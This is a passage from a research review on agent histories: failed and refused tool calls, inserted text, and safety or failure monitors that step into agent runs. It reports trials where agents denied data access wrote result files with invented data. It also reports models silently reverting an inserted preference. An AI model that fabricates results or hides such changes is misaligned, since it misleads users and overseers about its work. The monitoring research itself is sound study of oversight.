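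In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored sentences from its own other runs about as often as it ignored another model's. Whether it ignored a sentence depended on how well the sentence fitted the reasoning before it. Even a command that an agent uses routinely can therefore be off-policy if nothing earlier in the run led up to it.

Inserted sentences often changed the next few lines without changing the decision. In the blackmail scenario, between 62% and 65% of the off-policy sentences led to an immediate change of plan, nearly as many as the 67% for resampled ones, but they affected the outcome far less. The models probably soon returned to their original plan. That would make them harder to steer, but it is not a loss of competence. The experiment measured what the models decided to do and included no task they could fail. If anything, the result is evidence against the idea that a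 model becomes erratic after a sentence it did not write, because an erratic model would have changed its decision more often.

Models can also return to their usual answers after an entire turn they did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its normal preference in 210 of 652 conversations (32%) in which an inserted earlier turn had stated the opposite preference. In 53% of those 210 cases, it did not mention the change. When the researchers simply asked 14 models to continue conversations with a replaced turn, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

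Returning to its original reasoning helps a model if that reasoning was right. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a single correct step written by another model, the reasoning models typically wrote something like "wait", confirmed that the step was right and carried on. Even after false statements or irrelevant text were inserted, the models' expressions of doubt returned to their normal rate within about five sentences, and most models still reached the right answer.

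Longer interruptions can do lasting damage. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models with a passage of their own reasoning from a different question, roughly a fifth as long as their full reasoning on that question. Fifteen open-weight models then solved on average only 74.9% of mathematics problems and 59.1% of coding problems that they had all solved reliably before. Each model had written the inserted text itself, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain the loss. But the text was unrelated to the problem, which made it both off-policy and useless. Greater ability did little to help models recover. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the fifteen at mathematics, recovered in 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, recovered in 98.4%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable agent will cope better with an interrupted history, and would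 have to test each one.

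## Failed and refused actions that stay in the history

A refused action stays in the history along with the refusal, just as a failed tool call stays there with its error message. Most experiments use failed calls, but the results are also relevant to refusals, which often reach the agent in the same form as error messages. In ordinary use, the agent wrote the failed command itself, so if leaving the command in the history hurts later performance, the effect is hard to attribute to unfamiliar text.

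A failed call that stays in the history can make the agent either less or more likely to repeat it. The error message is evidence that the call does not work, which should discourage a repeat. But language models also tend to imitate the text they have just read, so the agent may copy the failed command.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured these two influences separately in six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models used tools in a simulated office or repaired short Python programs. Let *P(a | h)* be the probability that a model writes the call *a* after the history *h*. Once *a* has failed and is on record, the logarithm of this probability changes by

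log *P(a | h, a, error)* − log *P(a | h)* = copying + warning.

Copying is the change when the history contains *a* with a neutral reply that doesn't indicate whether the action worked. Warning is the further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply. If error messages worked as intended, the warning would be negative and would outweigh the copying.

All six models became more likely to write the failed call again. In the office tasks, the average probability of picking it from four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error messages made models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but the copying effect was far stronger. When the models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), the smallest model reproduced the failed call exactly in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B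 never did.

In the error message, neither a hint about the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call in the message roughly doubled that probability, and a second failure of the same call raised it about 28-fold. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect. A refusal that quotes the refused command may therefore make a small model more likely to try it again.

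Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding, and varied how the harness recorded failures.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it with its error message | 42% | 31% |
| Kept it and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced it with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
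| Deleted it | 33% | 80% |
| Kept it but made the model unable to write it again | 42% | 8% |

Because there were so few tasks, only the instruction's gain in success was clearly more than chance. Preventing repeats did not help the model solve more tasks, partly because in 18% of its actions it wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call.

Deleting failed calls led to the most repeats. This seems to contradict the finding that models tend to copy failed calls left in the history, but the failed calls had different origins. In the first experiment, Gumaan made them by corrupting correct calls, and the models would rarely have written them unprompted. In the free runs, each failed call was the model's own first choice. Deleting it restored the exact history that had led to it, so greedy decoding produced the same call again.

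Deleting a failed call from the history therefore prevents repeats only if the agent is less likely to make the call when it can't see the failure than when it can. An agent that samples its actions at random may choose differently the second time, but the calls that fail in practice are disproportionately ones the agent is inclined to make.

Larger models can have the opposite problem: they don't repeat a failed call when they should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how models respond to temporary failures, such as a dropped connection, where the right response is to repeat the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated it in at most 37% of cases.

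### How errors lead to other errors

An agent that never repeats a failed call may still make more mistakes of other kinds. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-conditioning" for a model becoming more likely to make a mistake when its history contains its earlier ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. To vary the number of past errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

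Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so length alone was not a problem for them.

Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of the most likely continuation. Another reason they suggest is that the models no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns and seem to work out each turn afresh. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but the task made this easy, since a model needs only the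 last total to continue.

The models in this experiment got no error messages when their answers were wrong, and their task was much simpler than an agent's work. Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in published descriptions of failed agent runs, and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. An agent may also repeat its mistakes because it is stuck on a task it cannot do.

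In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors from task difficulty. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when it took no invalid actions and 8.2% of the time when it took at least one. Part of this 32-point gap is a selection effect, since harder tasks cause more errors.

To remove the selection effect, the researchers copied unfinished runs and inserted invalid actions with their error messages into some copies and neutral turns of the same length into others. The invalid actions changed nothing in the simulated house, and every copy had the same number of steps left. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate for insertions a quarter of the way and halfway through the run.

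| Turns inserted | Errors (quarter / half) | Neutral turns (quarter / half) | Extra loss from errors (quarter / half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

Two errors cut success by about 6 points, but neutral text of the same length cuts it by 3 to 4. The errors themselves account for a drop of 2 to 4 points, which does not clearly grow with the number of errors. This effect is real but far smaller than the gap in ordinary runs, so harder tasks probably explain most of that gap. Qwen3-8B could also write only 256 tokens per turn, which left little room for the kind of reasoning that removed self-conditioning in the running-total task.

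Wang and colleagues also deleted the agent's own failures from its history. Deleting the latest failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The second figure comes from different runs, in which the agent had already failed at least twice, so the larger gain does not mean that the second failure did most of the harm. Deletion also shortens the history, which helps by itself.

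*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) may help explain why neutral text does so much harm, because it measures parts of the work separately. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, processed a list of 400 records. For each one, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Without added text, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The error rate for the rest of the work barely changed, at 0.6% of steps with the text and 0.8% without it.

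The count is the part of the task that the model has to carry forward from its own earlier answers. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of those answers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. If a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. It was tested in 15 runs where irrelevant text had made the count wrong. The reminder corrected the count for the rest of the run in four of them, and in five the count was never right again.

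Serval's experiments suggest that an agent whose history fills up with refusals might still handle each file correctly but lose track of how many it has finished. The experiments added text instead of failed calls, however, so they do not show what a refusal does. Repeating the rules is not a safe remedy. When the task's rules preceded every record, in all eight runs on the main test machine the model took at most 25 steps to misjudge whether a code was new.

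### Keeping, removing or annotating the failure

Developers disagree about what to do with failed calls. Woo and colleagues cite Yichao Ji of Manus, a company that makes agents, who advises leaving them in the history so that the model can see what did not work. Some tools clear old results, mainly to save room.

To compare these choices, Woo and colleagues replayed the same histories up to the failed call and changed only how the model learned of the failure. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on software that always gives the same output for the same input. There were three kinds of failure, each with a different correct response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the argument if the error message names one, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

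In one version, the failed call and its error stayed in the history unchanged. In another, the harness removed both and added a note to the user's original request. The note described the call, the error and how to respond, so the model could still see that the call had failed. A third version kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it.

Keeping or removing the failed call made a large difference for Llama-3.3-70B. When the failure could not be fixed, the model stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the unchanged history, 2% with the call removed, and 100% with the call kept and the note added. Llama-3.1-8B also carried on after the call was removed, and it did not stop in any of 60 cases when the sentence "Do not call any tool again" was added to the note. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the instruction came in a new message after the failed call. The difference was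 much smaller for the other models, whose average scores with the call kept and with it removed were within 0.2 points of each other.

The researchers also inserted failures at 30 points in real coding sessions. The table shows how often two Qwen models then chose the correct next action.

| What the model read | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call, unchanged | 21% | 23% |
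| Note only, failed call removed | 51% | 46% |
| Failed call and note | 56% | 58% |

Both versions of the note helped a lot, partly because the note said what to do. Keeping the call as well added 12 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 4 for the other model, though the 4-point gain could be chance. All 30 points came from only six sessions.

In a small trial, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write a result file, but the service denied access. With ordinary error messages, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the other runs, they wrote a result file with invented data. When the harness kept the failed request and added a note, both models reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote the file. The harness had to recognize the type of error itself, which is difficult in general. On one benchmark with error messages that its rules had not been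 written for, it gave the right advice for only 30% of failures.

### When a clean history is wrong

The failures described so far mostly had no effect outside the agent's history. But mistakes often do have such effects, and these remain after a harness cleans up the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this with a planning task in which agents look up values and save them in a grid. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had just saved a wrong value, and had gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continue each run from several versions of its history, with the wrong value still in the grid each time.

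When the history showed the mistake unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few values right. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while an empty note of the same length made no difference. When the researchers instead rewrote the mistaken action so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, the models got only 44% right, even though they could see the correct value. They probably took the value as already saved and did not go back to fix it. But this would not explain more than half of the loss, which was in other parts of the grid.

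The honest note had advantages besides its honesty. It came as a message from the user, while the false record was in the agent's own voice, and it included an explicit statement that something remained to be fixed. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, and stopped runs just after an agent had changed some data. They then either kept or undid the change, and separately set the history to report success or failure. The table shows how often gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 went on to complete the whole task, over 1,040 runs.

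| What the history reported | Change undone | Change kept |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. The same success message hurt performance when the change was missing and helped when it was present, so the wording of the record cannot explain the pattern. The test was also run on six more models, and for six of the eight in total, the effect of a success message clearly depended on whether it was true.

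These results fit the idea that false information harms an agent's performance even when it looks like an ordinary part of the agent's history. In this experiment, gpt-5.5 reasoned before it acted, but a false report of success still lowered its success rate from 67% to 41%. Reasoning may help a model avoid copying its mistakes, but the model cannot learn that its history misstates a fact unless it also checks.

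When the history falsely reported success, the models sometimes found out, by checking or otherwise. They sent the missing request again in 53% of these runs, compared with 10% when the change had really been made. A false failure report can instead lead a model to repeat an action that already worked. In tasks where the action added a new database entry, claude-sonnet-5 added an exact duplicate in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report.

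### One deletion that helps and one that misleads

Suppose the agent fixing the build calls `delete_dir`, a tool its harness does not have. The harness returns an error and a long list of the available tools. The agent tries again with a different argument and gets the same reply. Neither call changed `build`, so the history will still match the files if the harness deletes both attempts.

Whether deleting the failed attempts helps depends on how likely the agent is to make the call from a clean history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would make the call 10% of the time from a clean history and 40% of the time with two failed attempts on record. Deleting them cuts the chance of a third attempt from 40% to 10% and frees up room in the context. But if `delete_dir` is the agent's usual way to remove a directory, and it would make the call 90% of the time from a clean history, deletion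 raises the chance of a third attempt to 90%. The harness can avoid this by replacing the two attempts with a one-line note that the tool does not exist and that `build` is unchanged.

Suppose that an agent lists the contents of `build`, which include `notes.md`, and then runs `rm -rf build`. The command deletes the notes and everything else except a locked subdirectory, and returns "Permission denied". A harness that removes failed calls would delete this exchange because of the error. The latest information in the history is then the old listing, which still shows `notes.md`. The agent may tell the user that the notes are safe, or plan its next steps as if the file still existed.

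Keeping a failed delete command and its error message in the history is better than removing them, but it may not be enough. The agent could take "Permission denied" to mean that nothing was deleted, even if some files are gone. The harness would have to list the directory again and add the remaining files to the history. A refused command can't cause this problem because it never ran. If the refusal were removed from the history, the agent would still be right about its files, but it wouldn't know that the monitor had refused the command.

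## Trials of stepping in while an agent works

Most of the experiments so far changed an agent's history by hand. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) attached a monitor to working agents and let it step in whenever it predicted a run would fail. The monitor was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, but it often made the agents perform worse. One agent answered 64% of a set of questions correctly on its own and less than 39% with the monitor.

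### Recoveries and disruptions

The researchers ran the same tasks with and without the monitor, so each pair of runs has one of four outcomes.

| | Succeeds with the monitor | Fails with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | No change | Disruption |
| Fails without it | Recovery | No change |

Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the monitor, *r* the recovery rate among those failures and *d* the disruption rate among the successes. Then

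change in success rate = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The monitor helps if *p* is above the threshold *p** = *d*/(*r* + *d*) and does harm below it. When an agent seldom fails, the monitor can rescue few runs because most would have succeeded anyway, and it could spoil many of those.

The researchers tested this in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the monitor. The monitor turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and about 56% of successful runs into failures, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is above this threshold, the monitor should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points, and the measured gain was 4.7.

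The formula only restates the change in success when *r* and *d* come from the same runs as that change. It makes a prediction when they come from a pilot and the monitor is then used on other tasks. In the full trial with 202 ALFWorld tasks, the same kind of intervention raised success, as it had in the pilot, but by a different amount, 1 to 2 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying such a monitor, but a pilot this small leaves much uncertainty. If they ran each pilot task three times, as in most of the trial, the agent succeeded in about 16 of 150 runs and the monitor spoiled nine of those successes. That result is compatible with a true disruption rate from 30% to 80%, which puts the threshold between 71% and 87%. Uncertainty about the recovery rate widens this range.

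They also attribute the gains on ALFWorld to *d*/*r* being below 1, but the rates as they define them give a ratio of 4.7 (56% divided by 12%). The ratio is below 1 only when calculated from the number of runs, because there were more recoveries than disruptions. They advise against intervening when *d*/*r* is above 1, so anyone who applied that advice to the rates would turn the monitor off on ALFWorld, the one benchmark where it helped.

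### The critic and its effects

The monitor, which the researchers call a critic, was a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labeled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that the critic gave a random step from a failing run a higher probability of failure than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. It stepped in when it put that probability above 60%, up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

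The trial compared two interventions. "Rollback" undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and had the agent try again, normally with a warning. This is close to resampling, although Vasudev and colleagues do not specify whether the undone action stayed in the history. "Append" kept the action and added a message that it "may lead to task failure", with a request to reconsider, so it shows the effect of a warning without changing the action. The researchers tested both interventions in four settings, using either the critic's raw predictions or predictions calibrated to match how often runs failed.

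The agents were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They worked on the ALFWorld tasks, 100 questions from HotPotQA and 30 tasks from GAIA. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA tests general assistants that use the web and other tools. The table shows success rates averaged over repeated runs, usually three.

| Benchmark | Agent | No monitor | Best of the four settings | Worst of the four settings |
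|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen | 57.0% | 54.7% (−2.3) | 49.7% (−7.3) |
| HotPotQA | GLM | 70.3% | 70.3% (0.0) | 66.7% (−3.6) |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax | 64.0% | 38.5% (−25.5) | 34.7% (−29.3) |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9% | 14.5% (−4.4) | 8.9% (−10.0) |
| GAIA | GLM | 34.4% | 31.1% (−3.3) | 23.3% (−11.1) |
| GAIA | MiniMax | 46.7% | 16.7% (−30.0) | 12.2% (−34.5) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8% | 8.6% (+2.8) | 6.9% (+1.1) |
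| ALFWorld | GLM | 14.7% | 15.8% (+1.1) | 13.4% (−1.3) |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax | 16.1% | 16.6% (+0.5) | 15.3% (−0.8) |

The paper's headline figures, a change of 0 to −26 points on HotPotQA and up to −30 on GAIA, are for each agent's best setting. MiniMax's losses on these two benchmarks are far too large to be chance. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that the trial could reliably detect changes of at least 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld, and most of the other changes are smaller than that. They treat Qwen's 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld (p = 0.014) as evidence of a benefit but not as a precise estimate of its size.

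MiniMax often failed because repeated interventions used up its steps before it gave an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. But the number of interventions cannot fully explain its failures. With the uncalibrated critic, GLM faced nearly as many interventions per task as MiniMax (2.5 versus 2.8), yet under rollback GLM's score on HotPotQA stayed the same while MiniMax's fell by 26 points.

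### False alarms on correct answers

The critic raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one set of runs with Qwen on HotPotQA, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, although Qwen alone answered 58 of the 100 correctly. The critic therefore intervened at least three times on at least 36 questions that Qwen could answer unaided. A critic can rank runs well and still put most of them above its threshold. The trial is better evidence about frequent false alarms than about accurate monitors.

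The researchers also intervened at random to test whether the critic's timing mattered. The table shows Qwen's HotPotQA scores with calibrated rollback.

| When the monitor stepped in | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| When the critic predicted failure (threshold 60%) | 51.0% |
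| When the critic predicted failure (threshold 70%) | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

Random interventions did about as much harm as the critic's, so most of the harm seems to come from intervening at all. But the critic's 51% is below the 54.7% average for the same setting in the main trial, so the critic's advantage over random timing could be anywhere from two to six points.

Nearly all of the harm came from interventions at the first two steps. In every disrupted run the researchers examined, the agent would have finished correctly within those steps if left alone. Asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man", Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. In another run, Qwen had identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected. When Qwen started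 searching, the critic objected to that too, and the run ended without an answer.

At step 0, the history contains little more than the question, so it can hardly have become unfamiliar. A better explanation is that the critic misled the agent by warning it that a correct answer was probably wrong. It is reasonable for an agent to take such a warning seriously. These runs also had no long task left to complete, so they provide little evidence about an agent that must continue for another 30 steps after a refusal.

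Early interventions caused the harm on HotPotQA but helped on ALFWorld, so avoiding them is not a general remedy either. When the monitor could step in only after step 5 on ALFWorld, Qwen solved 4.3% of tasks with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% without a monitor.

### Warnings, perfect critics and plain reruns

If warnings mislead agents, removing them should raise scores. On HotPotQA, Qwen's score without warnings rose from 49.7% to 52.0% in the append condition but fell from 54.7% to 53.7% with rollback. GLM scored about 2 points lower without warnings in both conditions. Silent append should have no effect, because the action stands and the agent reads nothing new, but Qwen still scored 5 points below the 57% it reached without a monitor. Unless silent append changed something else, a 5-point difference in this trial can be due to chance.

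More detailed warnings, in which the agent's own model wrote an explanation based on the task and the suspect action, had mixed effects. In the append condition, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unmonitored score, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The researchers also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve if it stepped in only on runs that would otherwise fail. They compared this with letting the agent finish twice and always picking the better run.

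| Agent, on HotPotQA | No monitor | Rollback with a perfect critic | Better of two full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.0% | 64.7% (+7.7) | 68.0% (+11.0) |
| GLM | 70.3% | 75.0% (+4.7) | 77.0% (+6.7) |
| MiniMax | 64.0% | 68.0% (+4.0) | 75.0% (+11.0) |

Vasudev and colleagues say in their text that picking the better run gains 11 to 17 points, but their table shows 7 to 11. Both methods require perfect knowledge of which runs fail, so neither gain is available in practice.

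The last column also shows how much an agent's results vary by chance. Taking the better of two ordinary runs adds 11 points for Qwen, so on 11% of the questions Qwen fails the first time and succeeds the second. Since it fails 43% of the questions, a rerun "recovers" about 26% of its failures (11/43). By the same logic, a rerun "disrupts" about 19% of its successes (11/57). Rollback with a perfect critic rescued only 18% of the failures, fewer than a rerun would have.

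The Qwen runs for which the researchers list individual cases had 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries. A plain rerun would produce about 11 of each, so the disruptions alone are not evidence that the monitor did harm. The researchers' total recoveries and disruptions for each agent imply gains for Qwen and GLM and almost no change for MiniMax. These totals contradict the success rates, which are safer to rely on.

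Coding agents vary in the same way. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Giving the agent a larger token budget, with no intervention, turned 4.4% of all tasks from failures into successes and 3.5% from successes into failures. Researchers need to subtract changes like these from recovery and disruption rates to estimate the effect of an intervention.

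### Trials in which stepping in helped

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) solves this problem with a placebo. Agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and applying product recalls. A supervising model watched each run and could replace one action just before it had an irreversible effect. The researchers then restored the shop to its state before that action and had the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and, as the placebo, five times from its own original action.

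As a placebo, the researchers restarted failing runs from a random step with the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, they could have credited such successes to the monitor.

Five supervisors raised the success rate on 62 failing runs by 31 to 46 points more than the placebo did. On 25 runs that were heading for success, each supervisor stepped in one to eight times, and their average effect was between 0.0 and +0.8 points. In most of these false alarms, the supervisor replaced the agent's refund or email with another one, and the agent then finished the job as usual. An action that someone else wrote therefore does not always make an agent fail. However, there were only 17 such interventions, and the researchers had chosen runs that usually succeed after a restart.

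In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly decided before every tool call whether a reviewer would check it. The agents were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. On customer service tasks for a simulated shop, the researchers tested nine rules for GPT-5 nano, each sending one kind of call for review. All nine were estimated to raise the share of tasks solved. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only look up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing the ones that fetch account details helped.

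In a second test, on a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's use of one tool, which converts dates into timestamps, raised its score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). These reviewers could supply a better action, whereas the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* only signaled that something was wrong.

The content of a warning matters in the same way. Xu and colleagues stopped a coding agent at points where it had gone wrong, inserted different critiques into otherwise identical histories, and checked whether the agent then fixed more tests than it broke.

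| Inserted critique | Runs that recovered | Working tests that the agent broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic, of the same length and style as the correct one | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Correct diagnosis and direction | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| Correct, but five turns late | 46.0% | 8.5% |
| Wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The generic critique changed little, so extra text did no harm by itself. A wrong critique did a lot of harm, although it was just as fluent. The agent had learned to write and follow critiques of this kind, which may make it more responsive to them than other agents are.

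Even a request for fresh information can spoil a run. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied ALFWorld runs by Qwen3-14B and had the agent take an extra look around the room in one copy. When the agent's information was already correct, the extra look rescued 2 of 106 runs and spoiled 6. When the researchers first showed the agent an out-of-date observation, the extra look rescued 17 and spoiled 10.

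On a smaller set of tasks with correct information, an extra look lowered success by 9 points, and asking the agent to rethink its plan without new information lowered it by 15. This resembles the HotPotQA result in that asking an agent to reconsider is most damaging when nothing is wrong. After an out-of-date observation, the extra look rescued ten runs, and eight of them also recovered when the researchers hid what it returned, so some rescues apparently need only a small disturbance and no new information.

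In the same trial, Qwen3-14B solved 81% of a separate set of ALFWorld tasks when its information was correct and it could take up to 64 actions per run. *The Intervention Paradox* reported its ALFWorld gains for agents that were limited to 15 actions and solved 6% to 16% of their tasks. The two trials used different models and tasks, but clearly not every agent fails so often on ALFWorld that a crude monitor can only help.

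Agents also correct many errors themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 1,403 errors in runs of agents that use computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them unaided, often within a few steps, so a monitor that steps in at the first error will often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it.

### Isolating the effect of unfamiliar text

*The Intervention Paradox* does not show how a safety monitor would affect an agent's competence. Its critic stepped in when it predicted failure, not when an action was dangerous, and predicted failures and dangerous actions may occur at quite different points in a run. The agents were also weaker than the best current models, although Vasudev and colleagues describe MiniMax-M2.1 as large. Above all, each intervention changed several things at once. The agent lost a step, read a warning that was often false,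 and continued from a history that included text it had not written.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the unfamiliar text by copying runs at a point where the agent has proposed a harmless action, then continuing each copy in one of three ways. For example, the agent fixing the build might propose `cat build/notes.md`, which prints the user's notes.

| Arm | What runs and goes on record | What the comparison measures |
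|---|---|---|
| Control | The agent's own command | The agent's normal success rate from this point |
| Placebo | `awk '{print}' build/notes.md`, which prints the same lines but which the agent would almost never write | Against the control: the effect of unfamiliar text |
| Intervention | A refusal, or whatever else the monitor would do | Against the placebo: lost steps, new information, caution and direct cost |

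The placebo replaces the agent's command with an equivalent one that the agent rarely writes, leaving the files, the remaining steps and the facts in the history unchanged. Researchers can check that the substitute is off-policy by computing the probability that the agent would have written it. A fourth arm could substitute an equivalent command that the agent writes often. If this did as much harm as the rare one, the cause might be a mismatch with the agent's preceding reasoning, which mentions the original command.

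One odd command may disturb the agent too little to matter, so some runs should include several. Even then, a finding of no harm might not apply to a refusal in a format the agent has never seen.

The copies also have to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it too removed every difference. Comparing copies only with one another would have missed the problem, so a trial should also compare them with the original run.

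### How many runs a trial needs

Small effects need large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent runs. For a drop from 60% to 57%, this is 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.245)/0.0009, or about 4,200 runs per arm.

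Using the same tasks in both arms reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends running the whole benchmark about nine times per agent to detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 times to detect 1 point. The number falls with the square of the difference, so detecting 3 points would take about four runs. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), so four runs of it come to about 2,000 task runs per arm. A single pass is far from enough. Across 60,000 runs, the success rate of a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

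Vasudev and colleagues had at most 300 runs per setting on HotPotQA. Qwen's gain from picking the better of two runs suggests that about 22% of its paired runs differ by chance. If so, a trial of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, which is larger than the 5-point change they estimate.

Comparing whole runs requires a much larger sample when the monitor intervenes in only a few of them. If it intervenes in 18% of runs and lowers success in those by 3 points, detecting the overall drop of about half a point would take about 130,000 unpaired runs per arm. Copying runs at the moment of intervention avoids this problem by leaving out runs where the monitor never intervened. The copies should come from many different runs, since a hundred continuations from one point would give a precise result for that point but little information about others.

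## Pausing an action or deferring it to someone else

A pause adds no text to the agent's history. If the wait changes neither the action's result nor anything else in the world, the model's input is the same as in an undisturbed run, and so is the probability of each next action. A pause can therefore make the agent less successful only if it changes the action's result, changes something else that matters later, or uses up time the task needed.

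No published trial seems to have paused an agent, changed nothing else and measured how often it completed its task. The argument above makes a loss of competence unlikely if the environment doesn't change during the pause, but it doesn't show that pausing is harmless in practice.

The closest experiments each changed something besides the pause. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web agents up to three times, and more interruptions generally led to more success, but each one supplied information that the task needed. *PAUSE* (2026) resumed failed coding runs from just before the agent's first edit to the source code, with a new repair plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. The resumed agents solved 79 of 223 tasks, and agents that started over with the same plan solved 81. Resuming worked about as well as starting over, but the comparison included no agents that had the same plan and worked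 without interruption.

### What can change during the wait

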